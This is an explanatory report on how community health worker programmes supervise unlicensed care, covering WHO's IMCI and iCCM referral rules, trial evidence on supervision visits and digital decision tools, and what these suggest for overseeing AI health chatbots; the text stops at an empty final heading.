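# Supervising AI Health Advice: What Community Health Worker Programmes Can Teach

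## Community health workers, their supervisors and AI health advice

Community health workers (CHWs) give basic health care in the community after short training and without a professional licence. In many countries they test for malaria, treat children with pneumonia and hand out medicines, work that doctors and nurses do elsewhere. Health systems therefore send supervisors to visit them, audit samples of their cases, and set written rules for which patients they must send to a clinic. AI systems have begun to give health advice to health workers and patients, and somebody has to decide how people should check it. CHW programmes have faced a similar problem for decades.

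### Who the workers are and what they may treat

A common definition of community health workers (CHWs) comes from *What do we know about community-based health worker programs?* (Scott, Beckham and colleagues, 2018), a review of 122 earlier reviews for the World Health Organization (WHO). It defines CHWs as non-professionals, paid or volunteer, who work from home or from small health posts that have no doctor or nurse. They have had "at least some training, if only for a few hours", but less than two years of it. WHO's *Global curriculum guide for community health workers* (2025) instead defines the job by its tasks: health education, referral and follow-up, case management, basic prevention, home visits and disease surveillance.

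"Less than two years" of training can mean very different amounts. Hodgins, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing apples with apples*, found that workers with formal jobs, such as Ethiopia's Health Extension Workers, typically train for between a few months and about two academic years. Those who work regular hours without a formal job, such as India's Accredited Social Health Activists, commonly start after several weeks of training at most. Nigeria's Community Health Extension Workers train for three years, so Hodgins and colleagues consider them professionals whatever their title. The CHW label has practical effects. Nursing assistants in Uganda's smallest health centres do much the same job as Ethiopia's extension workers, but nobody thought of them as CHWs. Uganda passed them over when it introduced integrated community case management (iCCM), the sick-child protocol for CHWs,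 while Ethiopia gave that work to its extension workers.

What a CHW may do depends on the programme. Tasks in the reviews that Scott and colleagues collected include running rapid tests for malaria and HIV, judging whether a child is breathing dangerously fast, measuring blood pressure, injecting contraceptives, vaccinating, and dispensing antimalarial and antiretroviral drugs. For sick children, the limits come from a written protocol, a shorter version of the one WHO and UNICEF wrote for first-level clinics. CHWs' performance within such limits varies. Compared with physicians, trained CHWs detected possible bacterial infection in young infants with fairly high sensitivity and somewhat lower specificity, so they found most of the sick babies but raised more false alarms. They managed pneumonia well in some studies, but results were mixed where they had to handle malaria at the same time.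 A short task list is easier for a supervisor to check, and one of the reviews concluded that CHWs also do better with a clear role and few tasks.

Health systems hand these tasks down, a practice usually called task-shifting, mainly because they lack doctors. Hodgins and colleagues cite 2.9 doctors and 12.9 nurses and midwives per 10,000 people in WHO's Africa region, against 36.6 and 83.4 in its Europe region, and the African figures would be considerably lower in rural areas. WHO projects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030; *Eliminating ghost workers and optimizing resources to strengthen Community Health Worker programs* cites a projection of 6.1 million for sub-Saharan Africa. Hodgins and colleagues also point to some evidence that task-shifting helps even where clinicians are plentiful, because patients get care closer to home and from someone who shares their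 language. Nurse practitioners in rich countries are another example of task-shifting.

### How many there are

Published totals for community health workers differ by more than a factor of two. The Global Fund's web page *Community Health Workers* counts over 3.8 million in at least 98 countries. Exemplars in Global Health's *What are our global goals?* puts the number above five million, with about 2.3 million in India. Perry's introduction to a compendium of case studies reports 8.4 million in 29 countries alone, and considers even that a significant underestimate because it omits workers for non-governmental organisations and for many single-disease programmes.

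Much of the gap probably depends on whether volunteers are counted. In its list of national programmes, *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* gives Ethiopia 40,000 health extension workers and, separately, three million volunteers in the Women's Development Army. Counting those volunteers adds the equivalent of more than three quarters of the Global Fund's world total.

The counts for Africa are closer together. Africa CDC's *Africa Community Health Programme Continental Landscape Survey Report 2024* found over one million CHWs in 48 countries, about half the number the African Union wants by 2030. Asamani, Okoroafor and Mwinga (2025), in *Community Health Worker Requirements to Accelerate Progress Towards Universal Health Coverage*, put the number in WHO's African region at about 853,500, up 76% from 2018. They also show that a head count is a poor guide to the amount of care.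 A study in Burkina Faso, Nigeria and Uganda found that CHWs spent a median of 417 hours a year on health work, roughly eight hours a week. The region would be short of about 210,000 CHWs if all existing ones worked full time, and about 954,500 if they gave 30% of their time.

### From worker to district

The usual chain has four levels. The CHW is at the bottom and, by Perry's account, generally looks after one to two thousand people, though in some countries only a few dozen. Her supervisor, often a nurse from the nearest clinic or an experienced CHW, is responsible for a group of workers. The third level is the clinic or health centre, a term Hodgins and colleagues use for a facility that has at least some professional staff and normally serves 20,000 people or more. Officials at the district health office, the top level, collect the reports and plan staff and supplies. The lower levels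 send patients and data up the chain and receive medicines, protocols and corrections from above.

In practice, supervision is often weak. Last Mile Health, a non-profit organisation that builds CHW programmes with African governments, describes supervisors who cover large areas, split their time between coaching and administration, and cannot see in real time which workers need help. It says their coaching deals with general problems and rarely with the patient a worker is currently seeing, while district offices work with fragmented data and notice trends late. Last Mile Health is developing AI tools to fill these gaps, which gives it a reason to emphasise them, but the Global Fund also reports that many CHWs lack adequate training, supervision or pay.

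Programmes check the work in three ways. The most familiar is the supervision visit, in which a supervisor watches the worker see patients or talks through recent cases with her, looks at the register and the medicine stock, and corrects mistakes. WHO describes supervision as "observing and directing the correct and safe execution of tasks" and wants it to be supportive, meaning that the supervisor mentors the worker as well as inspecting her work. Programmes differ widely in supervision intensity, which covers how often the supervisor comes, how long she stays and how closely she examines the cases. Trials can test whether more intensive supervision improves care.

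An audit has the narrower purpose of measuring quality. The auditor compares a sample of cases with a standard. She can do this from the records, which is cheap, or a more qualified clinician can independently examine the same patients (re-examination). The two methods catch different errors. If a CHW overlooks a child's fast breathing, her register will show normal breathing and the right treatment for that finding, so only re-examination will reveal the mistake.

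Escalation rules state when a community health worker must pass a patient to someone with more training or authority. They apply before any supervisor hears of the case. In a sick child, convulsions or an inability to drink are danger signs that require urgent referral, whatever the worker thinks of the child's chances. Such a rule covers every patient, which supervisors cannot do through visits or audits. It fails, however, if the worker does not look for the sign or the family cannot get to the clinic. The equivalent in an AI system is a hard stop, a fixed condition under which the software must hand the case to a human.

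### Three arrangements for AI health advice

Current health chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. For supervision, the important difference between services is who handles the model's answer before it reaches the patient.

In some services the AI advises a health worker, who then decides. Ethiopia's HEP Assist, which Last Mile Health built with the Ministry of Health, is a call centre for CHWs with difficult cases. The worker phones a clinical supervisor, who consults an AI tool that draws only on ministry protocols and then talks the worker through the decision. The partners set it up because studies had found that workers managed only about a third of cases correctly at community level. By March 2026 more than 650 CHWs had used it in over 6,700 consultations, with a "resolution rate" of 90%. That rate is the share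 of callers who got the guidance they asked for. It doesn't measure whether the guidance was correct or whether the patient recovered. The next step is to give at least 1,800 CHWs direct access to the tool. It will then reach more patients, but workers will get its answers without a supervisor reading them first.

Many health workers already use AI without waiting for an official tool. According to Last Mile Health, the Community Health Impact Coalition, a network of CHW organisations, surveyed more than 200 CHWs in 12 countries. Eighty per cent used AI in their daily work, half had received no training in it or only very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override its recommendations. The sample was small, and it probably overstates use among CHWs in general because it came from workers the network could reach. Still, it suggests that some supervisors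 are already checking AI advice without knowing that it came from AI.

In a second arrangement, the AI deals with the patient and a clinician reviews its decisions. The clinician may check a decision before it takes effect (prior review) or afterwards, when the patient may already have acted (retrospective review). Google's research system AMIE and Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal both use this arrangement.

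In the third arrangement, a person asks a consumer chatbot a health question and decides alone what to do, with no one reviewing the answer. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue that this lack of clinical oversight creates its own risks, because most users cannot verify a medical answer and may assume that a fluent answer is a certain one. Companies do test their models. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes hundreds of physicians who write realistic health scenarios and detailed marking schemes, and further testing by physicians before release. This resembles an examination before a CHW starts work, but OpenAI does not describe any clinician who reads what the chatbot then tells a particular user.

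### How many people ask

The third arrangement is already very large. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The figure covers very different requests, from a worrying symptom to a healthier daily routine.

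*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15%, or about 40 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults, use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Making that decision is triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, which is also a large part of a CHW's job.

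Other polls found similar shares. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults did so in the past year. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) summarises a West Health-Gallup survey from late 2025 that found one in four. The questions differ too much for the three numbers to show a trend.

Some people use chatbots because they cannot get a doctor. Among Gallup respondents who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit and 14% said they could not pay for one. But more than half of respondents used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor, so doctors informally review some chatbot advice if the patient mentions it. Kikuchi and colleagues also found more use among upper-income adults (48%) than among lower-income ones (28%), whereas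 CHW programmes mostly aim to reach people with lower incomes.

### Why people compare the two

Community health workers and chatbots both give health advice without a medical licence, at a scale that doctors cannot match. The African figures above work out to one doctor for about 3,400 people, so requiring a doctor to see every feverish child would leave many children without any care. The gap is larger for chatbots. If a doctor spent five minutes checking one answer for each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users, the work would take 25 million hours, or a 40-hour week for 625,000 doctors.

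A licence also makes its holder answerable, because a regulator can take it away. CHW programmes make up for the lack of a licence by placing each worker under people who can correct her. Liu and Liu observe that responsibility for consumer chatbots is spread over developers, the firms that deploy the models and health care institutions, and that it is hard to say which of them should answer for a particular piece of bad advice. An existing system for supervising unlicensed advice therefore looks attractive, but whether it would work for software depends on details that differ between programmes.

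Supervision of AI health advice depends partly on who does the checking, who might be a nurse who knows the district, a doctor at a screen, or an employee of the company that sells the service. It also depends on how many cases that person sees and who picks them, because a reviewer who looks only at the cases an AI system has flagged will never see the ones it wrongly passed as harmless. Timing matters as well, since a correction that arrives a month later may improve the next patient's care but comes too late for a child with pneumonia. It also matters whether a reviewer who finds a dangerous pattern can stop the work that day or can only write it down.

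## The WHO sick-child protocol and its referral rules

The clinic protocol behind iCCM is called Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) and dates from the 1990s. *Adherence to the integrated management of childhood illness guidelines* (Krüger, Heinzel-Gutenbrunner and Ali, 2017) reports that more than 100 countries have adopted it. Health workers follow a fixed series of questions and examinations, then use charts to match the findings to a treatment or a referral. Both IMCI and iCCM contain explicit referral rules, and researchers have measured how often workers apply them and how many referred children reach a clinic.

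### The steps

The clinic version, WHO's *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness* (2014), covers children from two months up to five years; younger infants have a separate chart. The nurse asks what the problem is and then checks every child for general danger signs. She asks whether the child can drink or breastfeed, vomits everything, or has had convulsions, and looks to see whether the child is lethargic, unconscious or convulsing now.

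Next she asks about four main symptoms: cough or difficult breathing, diarrhoea, fever, and ear problems. She asks about all four even if the mother came about only one. The training text *Module 1 Assess and Classify Child 2 months up to 5 years* explains at the outset that a nurse who examines only the complaint can miss a second disease. If a symptom is present, she checks further. For a cough, she counts the child's breaths for one minute while he is calm. Fast breathing means 50 breaths or more from two months up to 12 months of age, and 40 or more from 12 months up to five years. After the four symptoms, she checks for malnutrition, anaemia and HIV, and looks at the vaccination record.

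The findings for each symptom put the child in a coloured box. Pink nearly always means urgent referral after a first dose of treatment, yellow means a specific medicine and a return visit, and green means care at home. The exception for pink is a child with severe dehydration and no other severe problem, who gets fluids at the clinic. These classifications are cruder than a doctor's diagnosis. "Pneumonia", for example, means a cough or difficult breathing with either fast breathing or chest indrawing, in which the lower chest wall pulls inward with each breath in. The nurse then treats the child, teaches the mother to give the medicine, tells her which signs mean she should return at once, and sets a date for follow-up. The *IMNCI Chart Booklet 2025* from Bhutan's Ministry of Health still begins with the danger signs and then covers the main symptoms.

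The version for CHWs, WHO's *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness* (2011), has far fewer branches. The worker looks for 11 danger signs and refers the child urgently if she finds any. Otherwise, she treats diarrhoea with rehydration solution and zinc, malaria with tablets after a positive rapid test, and fast breathing with the antibiotic amoxicillin. Her list of danger signs is longer than the nurse's because she can treat fewer conditions.

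| Danger sign for a CHW (always urgent referral) | What a clinic nurse does about the same finding |
|---|---|
| Convulsions; unable to drink or feed; vomits everything; unusually sleepy or unconscious; swelling of both feet | Refers urgently |
| Chest indrawing | Treats as pneumonia with amoxicillin, but refers if the child has HIV or was exposed to it |
| Blood in the stool | Treats as dysentery with an antibiotic |
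| Diarrhoea for 14 days or more | Refers if the child is dehydrated |
| Fever for 7 days or more | Refers for assessment if the fever has come every day for more than 7 days |
| Cough for 21 days or more | Refers for a tuberculosis or asthma check after 14 days |
| Red on the arm-measuring strap (severe malnutrition) | Treats if there are no complications and the child can eat therapeutic food |

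Whether to refer a child therefore depends on what the worker is allowed to treat as well as on the child's condition. *Coaching Community Health Volunteers in Integrated Community Case Management* (Shiroya-Wandabwa, Kabue and colleagues, 2018) reports that Kenya's community health volunteers do not treat pneumonia, so even suspected pneumonia without a danger sign is a reason for them to refer.

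### One child, with and without a danger sign

Suppose a mother brings a 14-month-old boy who has coughed for two days. The CHW checks for danger signs and finds none. She counts 44 breaths in a minute. The cut-off for a child over 12 months old is 40, so he has fast breathing, which she treats as pneumonia. She gives the mother 20 amoxicillin tablets of 250 mg, two to be given twice a day for five days, and helps her give the first dose. She explains when to come back and sees the boy again after three days. A clinic nurse would put him in the yellow box. If he had been 11 months old, the same 44 breaths would have counted as normal and he would have gone home without an antibiotic.

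If the mother adds that he had a convulsion that morning, the CHW must refer him urgently. His breathing rate still matters for the first dose of amoxicillin, which the CHW gives before he leaves, but it no longer affects where he should be treated. He would have to go even if he were taking only 30 breaths a minute, or if he were drinking well and playing on the floor. At the clinic, the convulsion would change his classification from "pneumonia" (yellow) to "severe pneumonia or very severe disease" (pink).

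Any one danger sign requires referral, however reassuring the other findings are. The worker does not have to add up points, which makes the rule easy to teach. A supervisor can also check a decision from very little information, since a ticked danger sign without a referral is an error whatever else the record contains.

### Why the rules send too many children

A rule of this kind produces over-triage, the referral of children who could have stayed at home. Keeping a child at home who needs hospital care is much worse than referring one who doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that a child with certain findings needs hospital care, *M* the harm of keeping a child who needs it at home, and *N* the harm of a needless trip. Referral is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, or equivalently when *p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*). If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless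 trip, the worker should refer at any risk above 1%. The rule would still be correct even though 99 of every 100 children right at that threshold would not need the trip.

Referring a child for any one of several signs adds to the false alarms. If each of 11 signs appeared wrongly and independently in 2% of children who do not need referral, about 20% of those children would show at least one. Real signs overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but each added sign would still raise it.

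The crude signs available at a clinic make the problem worse. WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) pooled studies of signs that might reveal a dangerous lack of oxygen when a clinic has no pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Nostril flaring identified 67% of the children who lacked oxygen and wrongly flagged 33% of those who did not. If 50 of 1,000 children with pneumonia lacked oxygen, a nurse using this sign alone would refer about 34 of them, along with more than 300 children who did not lack it. The guideline's expert panel warned that this many needless referrals could overwhelm the health system. The panel still suggested using nostril flaring together with other signs where there is no oximeter, but only by trained staff at health facilities.

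Families pay for a referral in fares, hospital costs and lost wages, and WHO has loosened one rule partly for this reason. Chest indrawing was a danger sign for CHWs in 2011, but in its 2024 guideline WHO suggests that CHWs treat it themselves with five days of amoxicillin and follow-up visits, provided that the programme works properly and the child has no general danger sign. Three trials, two in Pakistan and one across four countries in Africa and Asia, compared this with giving a first dose and referring the child. Treatment failed 34% less often in the children who stayed in the community. Deaths were about equal, but so few children died that the risk of death with community treatment could be anywhere from a third of the risk with referral to more than double it. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low and made the recommendation conditional.

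Children in the yellow box can also be over-treated. Four trials with 7,699 children found that amoxicillin for fast breathing alone cut treatment failure within 14 days by 16%. WHO's panel kept the rule to treat these children with amoxicillin but accepted that some of them probably gain nothing from it, while every course adds to antibiotic resistance. Nobody can yet tell by looking at the children which of them will benefit.

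### How often workers follow the protocol

Early evaluations of IMCI in Bangladesh, Brazil, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda found better care in the areas that used it. Later studies gave mixed results, and a recurring complaint was that health workers did not follow the charts. Krüger and colleagues used national surveys from Namibia, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, carried out between 2006 and 2010, on average ten years after the countries introduced IMCI. Observers watched 2,006 health workers' consultations with 6,856 children and recorded what the workers asked and examined.

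The workers asked about all three danger signs on the survey form (unable to eat or drink, vomiting everything, convulsions) for 11% of children in Namibia and Kenya, 14% in Tanzania and 31% in Uganda. They asked about cough in more than 80% of cases in every country. They counted breaths or listened to the chest in only 20% to 43% of all children, but in 81% to 92% of those they diagnosed with pneumonia. Many workers seem to have formed a suspicion first and then examined the child to confirm it. The protocol requires workers to examine the child first so that they also find sick children who do not look sick.

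These were clinic and hospital staff, most of them nurses and clinical officers, so the problem is not limited to people with short training. Physicians did no better than non-physician clinicians on many items. Recent retraining was associated with better but still poor practice. In Kenya, staff retrained within the past year asked all three danger-sign questions for 21% of the children they saw, compared with 8% for staff with no IMCI training. The true rates may have been lower everywhere, since people tend to be more careful when observed.

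Nurses may skip the questions about danger signs partly because the answer is nearly always no. In a trial in Burkina Faso, expert nurses found a danger sign in 25 of the 1,343 children in the comparison group, or about one in 54. A nurse who never asks will be right about most of her patients for weeks, so she won't learn from daily experience that the habit is dangerous.

CHWs have a shorter list to remember, but studies of their work also find large gaps. *Comparing program supervision with an external RADAR evaluation of quality of care* (Basil, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) reports an outside evaluation in Mali in which CHWs correctly classified 65% of sick children, and only 52% of those with pneumonia. Practice under a coach appears to help. Shiroya-Wandabwa and colleagues followed 58 Kenyan volunteers through six days of training, at least three weeks of coaching at a clinic and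 six months of supervised work. The share who examined children properly rose from 4% to 74%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the analysis had no comparison group and the volunteers' own trainers assessed them.

### From danger sign to clinic

After finding a danger sign, the worker must also arrange the referral. In a teaching story in WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for Sick Child in the Community* (2014), a boy called Joseph has fever, chest indrawing and a red arm-strap reading. The worker tells his mother that he must go to a health facility at once, explains why, and gives him a first dose of amoxicillin. The protocol also requires the worker to write a referral note and help to find transport.

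In practice, workers often don't complete the referral steps. In a survey of Ethiopian health extension workers, *Quality of clinical assessment and management of sick children*, the workers concluded that 55 children had a general danger sign, but they recommended referral for only 11, wrote a note for five and arranged transport for one. *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care* reports a much higher referral rate in records from rural Uganda, where CHWs had referred 78% of 229 children with a recorded danger sign. But those are the workers' own records, which leave out any child whose danger sign the worker missed or did not write down.

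The share of families who follow a referral varies widely. The review *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria* found six studies that measured it, with a median of 67% of referrals completed. In one Sierra Leone programme it covers, about 90% of patients referred with severe malaria reached the health centre, compared with 1% of those referred because their malaria test was negative. Parents seem to judge for themselves how sick the child is, and they may find a negative test reassuring.

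Distance and money probably matter too. In an urban settlement in South Africa, *Assessment of the uptake of neonatal and young infant referrals* found that 104 of 110 mothers had taken their baby to the clinic after a referral. Including ten more mothers, who denied being referred, lowers the rate from 95% to 87%. *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral* found that fewer than half of referred children in a Ugandan programme completed the journey. Most of the other families treated the child at home or went to a drug shop or private clinic. Most of those referrals, too, were for fever with a negative malaria test.

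The Ugandan study also found that children who had received a first treatment from the CHW were less likely to go on to the clinic. It suggests that parents see less need to travel when the child improves for a while, and a study in Tanzania supports this explanation. The first dose is meant to keep the child alive on the way to the clinic, so withholding it would be worse than having some families stay home. A home visit the next day might reach those families, and the Ugandan study recommends such follow-up.

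Losses at successive steps multiply. In the Burkina Faso comparison group, nurses referred or admitted 17 of the 32 children who needed it (53%). If 67% of those families, the median from the review, then completed the trip, only about 36% of the children who needed a higher level of care would reach it. The two figures come from different settings, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

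### The protocol on a tablet

Burkina Faso's Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) is software that puts the questions from the national version of IMCI on a screen in the right order and works out the classification. Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, evaluated it in eight districts, introducing it in four of them one after another in random order. One nurse watched each consultation, and a second, more experienced nurse then examined the same child.

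| Measure | Standard IMCI | IeDA |
|---|---|---|
| Danger-sign questions asked | 34% | 95% |
| All assessment tasks done | 54% | 79% |
| Children correctly classified, ignoring severity | 73% | 79% |
| Correct prescription for the worker's own classification | 78% | 77% |
| Unneeded antibiotic, among all children | 23% | 10% |
| Referred or admitted, among children who needed it | 53% (17 of 32) | 68% (15 of 22) |

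With the tablet, health workers left few of the protocol's questions unasked. The gains were smaller at each later step, however, and children were no more likely to get the right medicines. Supply may be part of the reason, since amoxicillin was in stock at 74% of visits to IeDA clinics and 90% of visits to the others. Referrals appeared to improve, but the figures cover only 54 children and the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also did not test the software separately from the six-day course, coaching meetings and monthly supervision visits that came with it.

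ALMANACH, an electronic algorithm derived from IMCI, and its successors ePOCT and ePOCT+ were tested mainly in Tanzania. The first ePOCT trial, *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests*, randomly assigned feverish children to ePOCT or ALMANACH. ePOCT differed mainly by adding blood tests and a pulse oximeter to the clinical signs. One of the blood tests measures C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that helps a clinician decide who needs an antibiotic. Antibiotic use differed between the two tools, and *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the C-reactive protein test and other changes in the algorithm.

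Tan and colleagues ran a trial of the digital tool ePOCT+ that randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian clinics and covered 44,306 consultations. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 23% of children with the tool and 70% without it. A week later, 3.7% of children treated with the tool and 3.8% of those treated without it had failed to improve or had gone into hospital unexpectedly, so prescribing fewer antibiotics did no visible harm. The 23% figure leaves out the quarter of consultations in which clinicians did not use the tool. The gap was still 34 percentage points when the analysis counted every child in those consultations as having received an antibiotic. Tan and colleagues note that digital tools in routine programmes in several other countries had cut antibiotic use much less or not at all. They attribute the larger reduction in their trial to the tests, the wider range of illnesses that ePOCT+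 covers, and mentors who showed each clinic how its prescribing compared with others.

The tool did less well on adherence. In a smaller Tanzanian study of 450 observed consultations, summarised in *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, clinicians checked 46% of 14 important signs and symptoms with ePOCT+ and 26% without it. Software that requires an answer does not ensure that the clinician examines the child.

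*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in prescribing in 32 Rwandan health centres, from 70.5% to 24.5%, though without random assignment. Uptake of the tool was again incomplete, at about 70%. Staff with the tool referred about twice as many children as staff in the comparison centres. But referrals did not rise when the comparison centres later adopted it, which suggests that the first group had sicker patients. When researchers telephoned families about a week later, only 9% to 14% of referred children had completed the referral, whether or not their centre used the tool.

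### What an escalation rule needs

These results suggest four conditions for an escalation rule, whether a CHW or a piece of software applies it.

The trigger has to be something the person on the spot can observe reliably. A colour on an arm strap is close to ideal. A breath count is harder to get right. In Mali, Basil and colleagues accepted any count within five of the clinician's, and only 55% of CHWs' counts met that standard. For the 14-month-old with 44 breaths, a CHW who counted 39 would have been marked correct and would have sent him home without treatment. A chatbot cannot examine the child at all, so it depends on a parent to notice and describe chest indrawing, which is one source of triage errors.

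Once the trigger is present, the worker should have to refer the patient. The Ethiopian workers knew about the danger signs in 55 children but recommended referral for only one in five. iCCM does allow judgement in the safer direction, because a CHW may refer any child with a problem she cannot manage. A hard stop in prescribing software works on the same principle if a clinician can add reasons to stop but the software cannot override any. The check also has to run every time, but in the ePOCT+ trials clinicians bypassed the software in roughly a quarter to a third of consultations.

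Referral also requires somewhere for the patient to go and a way to get there. Without these, a stricter rule only produces more referrals that patients cannot complete. WHO has adapted its chart *Management of the sick young infant aged up to 2 months*, which now includes instructions for trained clinic staff to treat a possible serious infection when referral is not feasible. This treatment is second-best, but it is available to babies whose parents cannot travel.

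Finally, the person who referred the patient needs to hear what happened. For this, iCCM uses a referral note and follow-up at least once a week after the child returns, until the child is well. Without this feedback, a CHW cannot find out that a family stayed at home, and her supervisor cannot tell whether a danger sign is identifying sick children or making families pay for unnecessary trips. The information also has to be accurate. In Rwanda, CHWs visited some of the families researchers could not reach by telephone, but they reported so many fewer treatment failures than the callers did that Kulinkina and colleagues left the visits out of the analysis.

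## Supervision visits: what the trials found

Health workers who skip a protocol step rarely learn from their own patients that it mattered, so programmes rely on supervisors to notice. Many programmes aim to send supervisors out more often, but visits are expensive, and studies comparing frequent with infrequent visits provide only weak evidence for doing so. What the supervisor does during a visit seems to matter more than how often visits happen.

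### Monthly or quarterly visits

*Quarterly versus monthly supervision of CBD family planning programs* (1984) reports a field experiment in a family planning programme that worked through local distributors in the Brazilian state of Piauí. The experiment cut routine supervision visits from one a month to one every three months. This saved money on supervisors' salaries and travel, with no measurable loss in new clients, repeat visits or the number of distributors who stayed.

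The likely explanation is that the visits had included very little supervision. In *Supervising community health workers in low-income countries*, a review of 22 studies, Hill, Dumbaugh and colleagues (2014) report that supervisors spent an average of 6 minutes a visit discussing the distributor's performance and 59 minutes collecting service statistics. Each distributor therefore lost about 48 minutes of discussion a year when visits fell from twelve a year to four. The trial also counted clients and departures, which would not show whether distributors gave wrong advice.

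Another direct comparison favours more frequent visits. Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices*, cite a trial in which primary-school teachers treated malaria. Teachers supervised monthly did 7.5 percentage points better than those supervised every two months. Treating a feverish child may give a supervisor more to correct than handing out contraceptives does.

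Non-experimental studies are just as divided. Hill and colleagues found five regression analyses of visit frequency and performance. Two showed a positive link, one among clinic staff and one among CHWs. In the 2022 analysis, each additional visit to professional staff was associated with a change of −0.4 to −1.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Such figures can also mislead, because if supervisors visit the weakest clinics most often, frequent visits will coincide with poor care even where they help.

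*Systematic review of performance-enhancing health worker supervision approaches* (Deussom, Mwarey and colleagues, 2022) is more encouraging. It found that 23 of 31 programmes with monthly visits reported higher productivity and performance, compared with one of four with quarterly visits. But the review included only studies with positive results, so it left out any programme in which monthly visits achieved nothing. Four quarterly programmes are also too few for a comparison.

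### What supervisors do with the time

A study of midwives in the Philippines helps explain the mixed results on visit frequency. Hill and colleagues report that midwives' performance scores rose with the number of supervisor visits in the group with improved supervision, but were unrelated to it in the comparison group. More visits seem to help only if each one is useful, although the same pattern could appear if supervisors found the better-run clinics easier to reach.

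A time-use study in Ghana supports the same conclusion. Health workers who had recently seen a supervisor but did not feel supported were no more productive than workers without supervision. Those who did feel supported had more than twice the odds of being productive. Only 15% of workers felt supported. Cause and effect are uncertain here too, since a productive worker probably gets on better with her supervisor.

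Supportive supervision is meant to improve what supervisors do during visits. Hill and colleagues list its usual elements: the supervisor reviews records, watches the worker with patients, tracks her performance, gives constructive feedback, teaches specific skills and works through problems with her. Ordinary supervision includes much less of this. A review of 54 descriptive studies, *Primary health care supervision in developing countries*, found that supervisors mostly handled administration and checking, and less often solved problems or gave feedback.

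The best result for a supportive package comes from Benin, among health workers trained in IMCI. Three years after the programme began, the share of children who received the recommended care was 27 percentage points higher in areas with the package than in areas with routine supervision. The study began as a randomised trial, but slow implementation forced the researchers to use a non-randomised comparison group, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the areas.

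Supervisors can learn to work in this way, by their own account. Karuga, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Supportive supervision of close-to-community providers of health care*, gave 48 Kenyan supervisors a six-day course. Six months later, supervisors and volunteers said supervision had shifted from control towards coaching and problem-solving. In Kitui county, supervisors also held fewer group sessions and joined volunteers on more home visits. In Nairobi, the frequency of supervision did not change. The study did not measure whether patients received better care.

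The 2022 analysis by Rowe and colleagues looked for features that distinguish effective supervision of professional staff. The effect of supervision was 9 to 12 percentage points larger where supervisors were themselves supervised, and 14 to 21 points larger where supervisors and health workers solved problems together. Training supervisors and using a checklist showed no clear benefit. These results are hypotheses to test in further trials, because the analysis tested many features, used a looser threshold for statistical significance than usual and drew on many studies with a high risk of bias.

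### A personal dashboard in Mali

One way to improve the conversation is to give the worker figures on her own performance. Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard*, tested this with 148 CHWs who went door to door looking for sick people in Yirimadio, on the edge of Mali's capital. Eight supervisors, who had no other job, each oversaw 15 to 20 CHWs.

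Every worker in the trial received unusually thorough supervision. Once a month, her supervisor spent at least an hour visiting households without her, asking how often she came and what she did. The supervisor then watched her work for at least another hour, and the two talked privately for about 45 minutes. Each supervisor's CHWs also met as a group every week. Observation and private discussion alone took about 21 hours per worker a year, compared with little more than one hour of discussion a year under the monthly visits in Brazil.

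Supervisors brought a printed dashboard to their private talks with about half of the workers, chosen at random. It showed how many homes the CHW had visited in the previous month, what share of sick children under five she had treated within 24 hours of the first symptoms, and what share she had treated without any of 23 possible protocol errors. It also showed the best-performing CHW's figure beside each of hers.

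Over six months, the dashboard added about 40 home visits a month to the roughly 500 that CHWs made without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 76, so the true gain may have been very small. Prompt treatment and error-free treatment each improved by an estimated 4 to 5 percentage points more with the dashboard, but these differences could be due to chance, so the trial leaves open whether the dashboard made CHWs more accurate. Home visits are probably the easiest of the three measures for CHWs to raise by effort alone. They could not avoid some protocol errors, because a national zinc shortage left them unable to treat diarrhoea correctly.

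The trial may also understate the effect. The same supervisors worked with both groups, and all their CHWs attended the weekly meetings together, so lessons from the dashboards could spread between the groups. Some CHWs who never received a dashboard said the idea of it motivated them.

Both groups improved over time by much more than they differed from each other. Between the three months before the dashboard was introduced and the six months after, average home visits rose from 294 to 522 a month, and error-free treatment rose from 50% to 67%. Intensive supervision may well explain some of this improvement, but there was no group without it for comparison. About half of the CHWs were new recruits, who would probably have improved with practice. The gains levelled off towards the end, when dashboards arrived late and left supervisors less time for their visits. All three measures came from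 forms that the CHWs filled in themselves.

### Planned and delivered visits

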